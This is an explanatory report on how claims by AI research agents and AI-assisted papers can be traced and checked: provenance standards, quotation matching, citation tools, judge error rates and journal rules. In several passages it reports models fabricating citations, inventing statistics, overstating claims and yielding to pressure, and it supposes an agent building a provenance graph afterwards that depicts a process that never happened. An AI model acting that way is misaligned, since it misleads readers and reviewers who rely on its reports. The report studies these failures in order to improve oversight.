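In one refuted statement, Kosmos reported a strong correlation between carnosine and a type of fat in the brains of one group of mice. The scientist who repeated the analysis found only a weak correlation that could be due to chance, and suspected that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some mice. The scientist could have searched the notebook for code that might have caused the mix-up. But comparing the statement with the notebook's output would probably not have exposed the error, because the code seems to have produced the wrong correlation. Such a comparison could expose the misattributed numbers described earlier, because in that case the paper disagreed with the files.

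Interpretations are harder to trace because they rest partly on arguments that aren't in any notebook. Kosmos found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane lipids in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, and concluded that this shift could help preserve the membranes at low temperatures. The scientist rejected the conclusion because such a small difference might not matter, and because the untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%. A reader can trace all three percentages to the data, but to judge the conclusion they also need to know how large a shift would affect a membrane and what else had changed in it.

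For such claims, Jing wants writers to discuss counterexamples and the strength of the evidence as well as list sources. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos often confuses statistical significance with scientific importance. A link to a correct significance test would not reveal that mistake.

Links can show how many analyses an agent tried before it found a result. In a diabetes study, Kosmos searched several databases for connections between five genes and any of 12 regulatory proteins, and reported one match with p = 0.042. With that many comparisons, one such match could easily occur by chance. A reader can open the linked notebook to check whether the p-value was corrected for the number of comparisons.

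The number of attempts also matters for the first outside audit of Kosmos. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of its hypotheses about radiation by comparing them with randomly chosen genes. They considered one well supported, that activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. The correlation was 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes (0.39%) did as well. But if Kosmos had searched thousands of genes for the strongest predictor, finding one this good would be unremarkable. The audit also used the same data as Kosmos. The task records should show how many genes Kosmos searched.

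Nusrat and Nusrat called a second hypothesis false because 76% of random gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong. That test used only four cell lines, so "unsupported" would be a better description. The third was a set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer. It beat 98% of random sets on one measure but was unremarkable on another.

### Later versions and a similar system from Google

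The Kosmos that scientists rated in 2025 has since been replaced. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls it "Legacy Kosmos" and describes a new version that writes its own code and talks with the user during the research. The paper does not discuss links from statements to sources, so the 2025 results may not apply to the new version. In a separate update, Edison Scientific describes checking findings against independent public datasets, which the 2025 version could not fetch by itself. Such checks could expose a result that arose by chance in the original data, which a link to those data cannot do.

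Google has built a comparable system. *ScientistOne* (2026) sets out its principle that a recorded chain of evidence must connect every claim, whether written by a person or a machine, to a source. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) divides this into two requirements: every claim must have such a chain, and the chain must support the claim. Kosmos was designed to meet the first. Google's system also attempts the second, using a program that compares each claim with the file it cites and tones down claims that overstate the evidence.

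Meng and Pfister report an audit of 75 papers on five computing problems. None of the references in papers by Google's system were invented, compared with up to 21% in papers by the other systems. The auditing software reran the code and confirmed all the scores that Google's system had reported. Some of the other systems described sophisticated algorithms, but their code contained only a simple rule of thumb. Google's researchers designed both the system and the audit, and none of the audit's four checks tests whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results.

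### Exact quotations that fall short

Software can check more if the answer quotes its source. *Verifiable by Construction*, published in September 2026, tested this approach with 14 models and 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. The models received sections of four clinical guidelines and had to follow each claim with a short passage copied word for word from them.

A simple program then looks for the quotation in the section that the model named. It accepts an exact match, or one that differs only in formatting, such as capital letters or curly quotation marks. It also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if at least two of the fragments are ten or more characters long and appear in the section in the same order.

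The ellipsis rule can let through a quotation that reverses the meaning of its source. If a guideline contained the sentence "This drug is not recommended during pregnancy", the program would accept "This drug is … recommended during pregnancy" as a quotation from it. This probably had little effect on the results, because ellipses appeared in at most 2.1% of quotations from every model except GPT-4.1-mini.

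Eleven of the 14 models attached a matching quotation to at least 90% of their claims. The other three were small models that left out quotations, altered them or put them all at the end. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged whether the quotations supported every part of each claim. The last column shows the results when the instructions asked for a passage supporting every point instead of a short passage.

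| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by quotations | Fully supported under the revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
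| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

The judge's ratings matched those of two members of the research team on about 90% of 70 examples. Another judge, Grok 4.3, was considerably stricter, so the percentages are less certain than the large differences between models. Results also varied between runs, and Claude Opus 5 reached 43% in two repetitions.

Most failures involved a detail missing from the quotation. Claude Opus 5 recommended discussing low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce a pregnant woman's risk of preeclampsia. The quoted passage confirmed the dose and purpose but did not mention when to start. In other cases, a model strengthened advice, extended it to more patients or presented an association as a cause.

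The missing evidence was usually available. A second search of the guideline sections found passages that would raise the supported share for Claude Opus 5 from 37% to 85%. The matching program confirmed that these passages existed, but only the model that found them judged whether they supplied the missing details, so 85% may be too high.

More capable models did not always do better, since GPT-5-mini scored twice as high as Claude Opus 5. This is partly because Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences, which need more support. But even for claims under 25 words, its quotations fully supported 59%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4. Changing one instruction had a large effect, which suggests that these models could quote better than they did by default.

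An exact quotation doesn't prove that the passage shaped the claim. Models were instructed to write a complete sentence first and then attach the quotation. Jing recommends finding the passage before writing the explanation, so that the evidence limits what the model can write.

### References that the model never writes

A model can distort a reference even after finding the right paper, because it normally writes out the authors, title and page numbers itself. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that removes this step. The model searches DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and gives the tool the key of the record it has selected. The tool copies the record from DBLP straight into the bibliography file, changing only the label the manuscript uses to cite it.

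Szeider tested the tool with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The table gives averages over three experiments.

| Method | Perfect | Incomplete | Wrong details | Wrong paper | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 28.2% | 16.4% | 6.7% | 18.6% | 30.1% |
| DBLP search, model writes the reference | 47.1% | 36.5% | 0% | 15.1% | 1.3% |
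| DBLP search, software copies the reference | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

With web search, the model changed the name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad" and sometimes invented page numbers. Searching DBLP stopped these errors, even when the model still wrote the reference itself. Copying the DBLP record directly prevented missing details. However, the test used DBLP records as the standard, so a mistake copied from DBLP would have counted as correct.

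Neither change did much to stop the model from citing the wrong paper. Some descriptions fit several papers, and a user could have told the model which one was meant. Google's system takes all its references from a database, which largely explains why it doesn't invent papers but doesn't show that it cites the right ones.

### When the system finds nothing

A model required to give a source for every claim may attach a weak one. Jing therefore wants systems to return an explicit "NO_EVIDENCE" message, and never answer from memory, when the documents they searched don't support an answer. Jing demonstrates the approach on a 29-volume edition of Kant's works but acknowledges that one case doesn't replace outside evaluation.

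*Verifiable by Construction* gave its models a similar instruction to say when they couldn't find guidance in the loaded guidelines. The experiment barely tested this instruction, because each question came from a guideline section that contained the answer. The scoring also didn't count these refusals as claims, so a model could have refused too often without lowering its percentage. A better test would also include questions that the documents can't answer and count both missed and unnecessary refusals.

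A model may justifiably refuse to answer because the sections it received contain no answer, even though the full guideline does. In that experiment, the search step found the section behind a question about 92% of the time. Jing proposes that the system record which documents it was supposed to search and which it actually searched, so that a reader can tell whether the search found nothing in the right document or never covered it.

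### What each design leaves to the reader

| Design | What the software can ensure | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Links to papers and notebooks | Every statement has a source to open | Whether the source supports it and the analysis was sound |
| Matched quotations | The quoted words occur in the named source | Whether they support every detail and keep their meaning in context |
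| References copied from a database | The reference matches a database record | Whether it is the right paper and supports the claim |
| "No evidence" message | A claim without a matching quotation does not appear | Whether the search was good enough |

The remaining checks require different skills. Almost anyone can notice in a few seconds that a quotation about aspirin doesn't mention 12 weeks. Finding swapped mice in a notebook takes someone who can read code, and deciding whether a one-point change in membrane fats matters takes a biologist. Quotation therefore suits guidelines and reviews, where a short passage is often enough to check a claim. It would help much less with Kosmos's own analyses, because a quoted line of output could be exact and still come from faulty code.

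## A proposed standard for recording how evidence supports each claim

A link shows readers where the evidence for a claim is, but they may still have to work out why that evidence is supposed to support it, as with the Kosmos conclusion about cooled mice. In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, under which research agents would record this reasoning for every claim in a form that software can read.

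### What existing records hold

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a common format for provenance, in 2013. Its data model, *PROV-DM* (2013), describes an object's history with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a printed book. An activity is something that occurs over a period of time, such as a statistical analysis. An agent is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Standard relations connect these types, so a record can show that a particular student ran an analysis that used a dataset and generated a table.

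Suppose a report claims that a drug cut relapses by 30%. A reader could use a PROV record to trace the report to a table and the table to the patient data. But the record would be the same if the table showed a fall of only 12%, because it has no place to state whether the table supports the claim.

PROV's nearest equivalent to a support relation is derivation, which means that one entity influenced another. If a painter mixes a color but never applies it, the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV treats derivation as "determined by unspecified means", so whoever writes the record has to decide whether influence occurred. A sentence can derive from a study that refutes it, so recording derivation does not establish support. PROV also has labels for quotations and primary sources, but a correct quotation may not support the claim next to it. Developers can add their own relations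 to PROV, so a standard for claims could extend it instead of starting from scratch.

### The graph and its typed links

Rasheed and colleagues require that verification take far less effort than generation (E_verify ≪ E_generate). An independent reviewer should be able to check the claims with only the agent's output, its provenance graph and the cited sources. An agent fails this requirement if the reviewer has to repeat experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs.

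The formula doesn't specify whose effort counts as generation. In the made-up example from the first section, checking 40 well-sourced claims took 200 minutes. That is far too long compared with the ten minutes an agent took to write the report, but very little compared with the two weeks a person would have needed. If the agent's effort counted, agents would fail the standard simply by getting faster. Rasheed and colleagues seem to mean the person's effort, since they compare checking The AI Scientist with doing its research by hand.

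For each question, the agent builds a graph with three kinds of nodes:

- sources, each with an identifier, a web address or DOI, an excerpt and a timestamp
- reasoning steps, each with the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it
- claims, each with its exact statement and its location in the output

Every link between nodes has one of four types: "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". The proposal doesn't define these further. In the drug report, a trial that found fewer relapses would support the claim, and one that found no effect would contradict it. A finding that the drug works only in adults might refine the claim, and evidence that patients actually took the drug might be a prerequisite. A "supports" link also has a number v between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the first node supports the second.

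A reviewer checks a claim by following the links back through the reasoning steps to the sources. Rasheed and colleagues call this part of the graph the claim's provenance path.

### Four measures and an example

The proposal scores an agent on four measures. The first three are fractions:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path / all claims

provenance soundness = citation pairs with v > τ / all citation pairs

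contradiction transparency = conflicts reported / all conflicts between sources

A citation pair is one claim together with one source cited for it, and τ is a threshold that each field can set for itself. The fourth measure is the average time in minutes that experts need to verify a claim. If they take times T₁ to Tₙ for a sample of n claims, then

audit effort = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / n

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the first three with an agent investigating whether retrieval makes a model's long answers more accurate. The agent finds four sources and makes three claims: that retrieval raises accuracy by 14–18%, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the gains hold across model sizes and domains. They first suppose that the agent goes from sources to claims without recording its reasoning.

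| Measure | Count in the example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | 1 of 3 claims traced | 0.33 |
| Provenance soundness | 1 of 4 citation pairs valid, with τ = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Contradiction transparency | 0 of 2 conflicts reported | 0 |

With a full graph, the agent scores 1 on all three. The example gives no figure for audit effort, which would require timing people.

The paper explains the 0.25 in two ways. The diagram's caption counts one valid citation pair out of four, which matches the table. The main text instead counts one claim out of four with a complete path. The second explanation can't be right, because the agent made only three claims and coverage measures complete paths.

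The two conflicts in the example don't quite fit the definitions either, because contradiction transparency counts pairs of sources that disagree, and each of these conflicts is between a source and a claim. If all four sources agreed and the report stated the opposite, there would be no conflicts between sources to count, and the measure would be zero divided by zero.

### What the formulas miss

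Coverage gives every claim the same weight. A report with 39 traceable background facts and an untraceable main conclusion would score 0.975.

Soundness is measured against one source at a time, so it penalizes legitimate comparisons. If one paper reports that drug A helped 60% of patients and another reports that drug B helped 40%, the two together may justify saying that A did better in its trial than B did in its own. Neither paper implies this alone, so both citation pairs would fail. Contradiction transparency covers only the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never finds the opposing studies has no conflicts to report.

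Audit effort doesn't measure whether the expert reached the right verdict. An expert who approved everything after ten seconds would give the system an excellent score. Irons and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by making about 30% of the answers wrong and recording accuracy, confidence and the share of answers accepted, as well as time. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a path. But a single link to a 300-page report could take longer to check than five links to short quotations.

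The graph's largest omission is a separate node for a run, a log or a table of results from an agent's own experiments. Its source nodes hold external evidence that the agent retrieved. The graph therefore has no obvious way to record, for example, that a fidelity of 0.9992 belongs to the baseline and not the new method.

Yin and colleagues, at Argonne National Laboratory, propose claim records that link each claim to its evidence. In their example, a draft includes the claim that a new method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The system stores the experiment log, the draft and the claim as separate objects, each with its own identifier. A link called an evidence binding connects the claim to the exact row and value in the log. When a checking program finds a smaller gain in the log, it records the verdict "unsupported" with both values. A reviewer can retrieve all unsupported claims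 in the final paper without reading the agent's thousands of logged actions.

The same log keeps rejected candidates and failed replications, so if one of 20 outcomes looks good by chance, a reader could find the other 19. The records can also be exported to PROV, with drafts, logs and claims as entities. But Yin and colleagues warn that a plain export would lose the evidence bindings and verdicts, so these have to go into extra fields or files.

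### How often the judge is wrong

Both proposals need someone or something to decide whether a source supports a claim. Rasheed and colleagues want software to do this while the agent is writing, and their example uses a language model's score for v. If the score is wrong, the soundness of the whole graph is wrong too.

Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, measured how often an AI agent makes such mistakes. Their system records each claim in a ledger with its evidence, a verdict, a confidence level and a short reason. There are four possible verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, doesn't establish it, or is mixed. Claims with any of the last three verdicts go back to the author for review. They tested the system on 2,335 claims from three public collections that other researchers had labeled.

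| Collection | Claims | Correct verdicts | Claims needing review that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims and abstracts) | 300 | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checks of public claims) | 500 | 84.4% | 96.3% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (climate claims) | 1,535 | 58.7% | 84.9% |
| All | 2,335 | 67.6% | 88.5% |

Labeling every claim as supported would have been right 38.5% of the time. Some of the errors, such as confusing a contradiction with missing evidence, don't affect the soundness measure. Judged only on whether the evidence supports the claim, the system was right for 1,875 of the 2,335 claims, or 80%.

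That error rate is still high for a system that decides which claims need review. It passed 770 claims as supported, but 165 of them (21%) should have gone to review. It also flagged 295 of the 900 claims that the evidence did support. It did worst on mixed evidence, recognizing only 44 of 192 cases, and contradiction transparency depends on finding this kind of disagreement.

With these error rates, a report in which 80% of the citations were sound would score about 56%, because the judge rejects many more good citations than it accepts bad ones. The measure could still rank reports correctly if the judge's error rates were the same for all of them, but it would be a poor basis for a fixed rule such as "reject any paper below 70%".

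The test was easier than real work in one way, because the system was given the evidence with each claim instead of having to find it. The model may also have seen the public labels in training. But deciding whether a few sentences establish a broad claim about the climate is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Chen and colleagues don't name the model behind the agent, so it's hard to guess how much better the best models of late 2026 would do.

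### A tidy graph written afterwards

An agent could finish its report first and draw the graph later, finding a source that fits each sentence and inventing a plausible reasoning step to connect the two. If the sources did support the sentences, the report would receive full scores for coverage and soundness, even though the graph described a process that never took place. Unfaithful citations are already produced this way, and none of the four measures would detect a graph made like this.

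Recording the links during the work makes it harder to invent them afterwards. PROV can treat a provenance record as an entity with its own author and date, so readers can see who made it and when. Yin and colleagues want a log that only allows additions, with digital signatures and a chain of hashes that makes later changes visible. They also want records to show which parts the system wrote during the run and which it reconstructed afterwards. These measures don't stop a model from recording a false reason during the run.

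Software can generate some links without querying the model. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis agent whose software uses the executed code to determine which values each new value depends on. The agent can attach a claim only to a value that exists, and can draw further conclusions only from claims already in the graph. In a test of how many claims in an answer could be recovered from the recorded evidence, the system scored 87.6%, compared with 78.5% for the best ordinary agent, which used GPT-5.4.

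The model still writes the sentence that describes the value. If the code calculates 12.3% for the second quarter, the model can attach it to a claim about the third. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". A reviewer can at least see which value is attached to the claim, and can spot the mistake at a glance instead of searching through the files.

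A graph built during the research can still contain many weak claims. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose graph runs from a research problem through hypotheses and experiments to findings and claims. An inspector looks for weak points, such as an experiment that doesn't test its hypothesis. The system then redoes the weak part and everything that depends on it, and returns to an earlier version if the repair makes things worse. It is supposed to write the paper only when every remaining claim has a valid chain of evidence.

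The system's claim support rate was 37.9%, an improvement on the 27% achieved by the best rival using the same model. But a reader who took "every claim has a validated chain" at face value would expect a rate close to 100%. Either the inspector approved many chains that the evaluation did not accept, or the writing step added claims that weren't in the graph.

### Cost, logs and delay

Apart from the objection that better models will make all this unnecessary, Rasheed and colleagues answer three practical ones.

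Critics say that graphs cost too much to maintain over a long project. Rasheed and colleagues reply that agents that organize their tasks as graphs have had lower costs and higher success rates. But those graphs help an agent finish its own task, and a graph built for outside checkers may not save the agent anything. Rasheed and colleagues also say that automated checks take milliseconds per claim. This is plausible for confirming that a path exists in the graph, but judging whether a passage supports a claim is slower because a model has to read both.

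Rasheed and colleagues use the case of The AI Scientist to argue against developers who think ordinary logs are enough, because its logs contained no reason for its conclusion about efficiency. A recorded reason would have been useful even if it did not reflect what happened inside the model. If the agent had written "higher accuracy counts as efficiency", a reviewer could have rejected that step immediately. To catch misattributed numbers, though, a checker may need only a log with exact links to the results.

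The last objection is that checking claims during writing slows the agent down. Rasheed and colleagues answer that a short delay prevents much longer debugging later. The length of the delay depends mostly on the people involved. Suppose a report has 40 claims, eight of them unsupported, and the judge makes errors at the rate Chen and colleagues found. It would flag about 18 claims, 11 of them needlessly, and miss one of the eight. At five minutes per claim, a person would need 90 minutes to check the flagged claims, compared with 200 minutes for all 40. That saves time, but not if the agent has to stop at each flagged claim and wait until someone is available.

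The basic promise remains untested. Rasheed and colleagues did not measure audit effort, and they don't say what score an agent needs to pass. Yin and colleagues propose an experiment in which reviewers look for unsupported claims with and without the new records. They want the comparison group to have the best existing records, so that the test doesn't exaggerate the benefit of the new ones. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled how finely to divide steps and artifacts into separate records. Records that are too fine turn the graph into another long log, while records that are too coarse hide errors.

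### Stopping a claim before release

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a workflow for writing papers with a language model in which the person responsible for the manuscript, rather than a score, decides whether work passes each of eight gates. The gates cover the scope, literature, methods, evidence, claims, disputes with AI reviewers, individual sections and final release. A claim can't pass without an identifier for its evidence, such as a DOI, a file path or a run number. The model must also label each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information.

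The placeholder lets an author leave a gap visible. To test how much this matters, Jha and colleagues gave two models four real papers and asked for a literature review on six topics, two of which the papers did not cover. The instructions required a citation for every topic. Neither model ever pointed out a gap. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations (25.2%), while GPT-4o-mini fabricated none but wrote confidently about the uncovered topics without any citation.

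When the rules allowed only the supplied papers and provided a placeholder, the models fabricated none of their 168 citations and marked 88 of 90 gaps. The ordinary instructions had encouraged fabrication by allowing citations from memory and requiring an identifier for each one. The test is good evidence for the written rules, but it doesn't show what human approval would add, because no person approved anything in it.

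Three smaller tests were less encouraging about rules that exist only in the instructions:

- Asked to report statistics that weren't in the data, GPT-4o-mini still invented a number in 16 of 60 cases under the rules. GPT-5.2 invented none in 30.
- When the models polished an approved paragraph, about 60% of the revisions still made the claims stronger, usually by removing a cautious phrase. Without the rules, all of them did.
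- When a user insisted that the editor would not accept placeholders, GPT-4o-mini gave in for 26 of 36 gaps and GPT-5.2 for two of 24.

Newer models may resist such pressure better. Jha and colleagues think separate software should enforce the rules, since it would block any claim without an evidence identifier regardless of such pressure. The software could check only that the identifier is present, so the manuscript owner would still have to open the evidence. The study did not measure how much work this takes. Owners who face hundreds of claims before a deadline may approve them in bulk, much as the readers in earlier experiments left links unopened.

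### Tracing a claim after publication

Gates and graphs both require the author's cooperation. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, outlines a system that third parties could run on anything already published. Anyone who came across a claim could see its history, including the chain of citations, the original data and a reliability score for each link.

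AI software would split documents into single claims and note whether each is new or taken from another source. It would trace citations backward and estimate likely connections where an author gave none. A scoring program would then carry trust scores along the chain, deducting for conflicts of interest and circular citations. The results would go into a public database, where people could endorse or dispute individual links.

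This could help with the many existing papers, which a new standard for agents will not change. It could expose an unsupported claim spreading from paper to paper, like the one Greenberg traced by hand. One careful check would also help every later reader of the same paper, whereas a reviewer's private check usually helps only one journal.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but expects errors to accumulate when models build on the output of other models. For example, if a judge is right about each link 85.3% of the time, as in the SciFact test, and its errors are independent, it will get every link in a four-step chain right only 53% of the time. People could correct links in the public database, but they would probably do so only for claims that many of them care about.

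An outside tracer also has no access to unpublished files. It could trace a number only as far as the agent's paper that reports it, so if the paper reported a baseline's result as the new method's, the tracer would miss the error unless the authors had released their records. It normally couldn't identify which documents shaped a chatbot's answer either. Forethought suggests treating AI output without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to supply them.

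That incentive works only if the low scores reach people who act on them. Forethought doubts that most readers would seek out such a tool. It suggests starting in fields where errors have serious consequences, with collections of checked claims that AI systems can search. Those systems would then use the scores even if no reader looked at them.

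## What journals and preprint servers require

The standards and tools described so far are voluntary, but to publish in late 2026, authors have to follow the rules of journals, conferences and preprint servers. These rules are much less demanding. They make people responsible for the text, and most also require authors to say whether AI helped write it.

### Who answers for the text

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced penalties for authors who submit unchecked machine output. His announcement, quoted by FlowingData (2026), cites arXiv's code of conduct, which makes each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, whatever tool produced it. The publisher Elsevier sets the same rule in its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026. So do PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, as summarized in Manusights'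 *PNAS AI Policy*, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, guidance from ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, adds that people must supply the right citations because AI tools may use sources without naming them.

The rules differ more in what authors must disclose, what anyone checks, and what happens to offenders.

| | What authors must disclose | What is checked | Penalty |
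|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | The new penalties don't depend on disclosure | Moderators screen submissions, but auditing references has not been part of their job | One-year ban |
| Elsevier | The tool, its purpose and the extent of human oversight | Research integrity; editors may also ask for records of AI use | Possible rejection for fabricated references |
| PNAS | The tool and its version | Copied text and AI-written text | Rejection, expression of concern or retraction, and possibly a ban from the journal |
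| ICLR 2026 | Any use of a language model | Citations, first by software and then by people | Rejection without full review |

arXiv imposes the ban only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model wrote. According to 404 Media, Dietterich's examples include hallucinated references and comments that the model left in the text, such as an offer to change a summary. CERN Courier (2026) also mentions an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich argues that readers can't trust anything in a paper with such errors. He told Nature that arXiv had punished misuse of AI before but had no standard sanctions for it, and that it publicized the new ones as a deterrent. Authors can appeal the ban.

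This high threshold limits the cases in which the ban can apply. Citing a real paper for something it doesn't show is rarely proof that a model wrote the sentence, since people make that mistake too.

*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 3,353 fabricated references on arXiv in August 2025 supports their doubt. If each affected paper had about 1.4 fabricated references, as in the Lancet audit, that would be about 2,400 papers in one month, and moderators would have to establish the evidence for each and hear any appeals. A ban may still deter people even if arXiv catches only a few offenders.

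Conferences can act more systematically because all their papers arrive at once. In 2026 ACL, a leading conference on language processing, rejected papers it had already accepted after software flagged suspicious citations and senior organizers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. ACL treats a fabricated reference as a violation whether a person or a model wrote it, so nobody has to prove that AI was involved.

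The broader 2025 NeurIPS policy allows the conference to revoke a paper's publication if its authors used machine-generated references without verifying that they exist, are correct and suit the context. The last condition comes close to requiring that a source support the claim. But when fabricated references turned up in that year's papers, the organizers suggested that they did not necessarily invalidate a paper. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objects that this response tempts authors to keep taking risks with the work they leave to models.

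Publishers also disagree about penalties. Naddaf and Quill asked several about theirs for *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026), and Springer Nature said it withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision instead if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. One Taylor & Francis journal, the *Review of International Political Economy*, is stricter and doesn't let authors resubmit the paper.

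### The PNAS retraction

On July 6, 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary about immune tissue in the membranes around the aging brain. 李 and 梅 (2026) describe the retraction notice in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"). The commentary's two authors asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and did not check the result before submitting it. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references match nothing in public databases.

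The authors broke the PNAS rule that makes them solely accountable for AI output and requires them to check it thoroughly. They also used AI to generate a figure, which PNAS forbids unless the software is the subject of the work or the editorial office has given permission.

The editors noticed that they could not verify some of the citations, though 李 and 梅 do not report why they checked. The commentary was retracted more than nine months after it was published.

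A title search at submission would have flagged most of the list within minutes. The programs that Manusights lists for PNAS screen mainly for copied or AI-written text. But Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, also uses one of them, iThenticate, to find references that only partly match published bibliographies, and then checks those by hand.

Checking only the identifiers might not have been enough, because a fabricated reference can include a real identifier. The software would also have to compare the reference's title and authors with the identifier's record. Even that comparison could not have shown the editors that AI had made the figure.

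The authors did not need a language model for this task. Ordinary reference software can copy the title, authors and journal for any identifier from PubMed, much as Szeider's tool does with computer science records. The papers the authors meant to cite probably existed. If they kept a correct original list, an editor could use it to rebuild the references in minutes, but readers of the published commentary had only Copilot's version.

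Whether such a paper should be retracted or corrected is debatable. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that his company corrects a paper if the authors can document where the process went wrong and show that the rest is reliable. The PNAS authors could explain the error, but it affected most of their references, and the figure broke a second rule. In a milder case, the *International Dental Journal* corrected a paper in which a model's suggestion had led to one corrupted citation.

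Retraction Watch reports that Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, want publishers to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz's team asks for a correction or retraction when the reference affects the conclusions. The second approach seems fairer to authors with one bad reference in an introduction, but an editor has to work out what each reference supports.

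Scholars whose names appear on invented works also aren't automatically told when an article citing those works is retracted. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an editor who wrote to all six scholars falsely cited in a retracted article. One of them, Sarah Richardson of Harvard, suspects that most hallucinated citations never come to light.

### Screening references at submission

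Publishers can check every new submission with the same kind of lookup the two audits used. In the Lancet audit, *Fabricated citations*, Topaz's team used software to compare suspicious references with PubMed's 37 million records, more than 160 million identifiers in Crossref, over 250 million works in OpenAlex, and Google Scholar.

The Swiss publisher Frontiers runs its own AI tool on incoming manuscripts. Its head of research integrity, Elena Vicario, told Naddaf and Quill that around 5% show potential problems with references, but that some flagged references turn out to be fine. The tool also looks for irrelevant and retracted papers, so the 5% is not the share of manuscripts with fabricated references.

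Even an accurate tool could flag nearly that many manuscripts by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 1,000, and each manuscript had 40 references, it would flag almost 4% of manuscripts with no fabricated references. Graf told Retraction Watch that simple tools produce false alarms because authors format references in many ways and often leave out the DOI.

Naddaf and Quill tested how far an editor could rely on the flags alone. Grounded AI ran its software on more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s news team checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. The team found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them. In another 22, the suspicious references were to real works. The remaining 13 were unclear, some because they cited non-English regional journals. A publisher that acted on the flags without a manual check would have wrongly accused at least 22 sets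 of authors.

Screening still saves a lot of work. For ICLR 2026, GPTZero's software checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to examine. At two minutes per citation, examining the flagged ones would take 300 hours, compared with more than 23,000 hours for all of them. The organizers rejected the papers in which they confirmed hallucinated references but would not say how many there were, so outsiders can't calculate the false alarm rate.

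Reviewers can't easily screen references for the journal. Elsevier tells them not to put a manuscript, or any information from it, into an AI tool, and NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* forbids sharing submissions with unapproved language models. A reviewer can still look up a reference's title in a database, but a journal that wants every reference checked has to run the screening software itself. IOP Publishing now does this for all the journals it owns.

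### Responsibility, disclosure and records

One argument for simply holding authors responsible is that they can find mistakes most easily. They chose the sources and should have read them, so they can quickly spot an invented title. The rule also applies whichever tool they used, and journals don't have to rewrite it when the tools change. Disclosure rules may put honest authors at a disadvantage if editors are more suspicious of their papers than of those by authors who say nothing. Bauchner and Rivara expect that the threat of retraction would make authors check their references more carefully.

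Making authors responsible for a paper helps readers only after someone has found a fault. A reader who doubts a sentence knows whom to ask but not where the evidence is. If a paper has eight authors, all eight are responsible for the reference list, though one of them may have compiled it, and each may assume that another has checked it.

Disclosure statements do little to help readers trace claims. Elsevier's suggested statement includes the tool's name, the reason for using it, and an assurance that the authors reviewed the content and take responsibility for it. Suppose a paper with 40 references and 200 claims states that its authors used ChatGPT to find literature and improve the wording. Readers still wouldn't know which papers ChatGPT suggested, whether anyone opened them, or which sentences it changed, so they would have to check the same 200 claims as they would without the disclosure.

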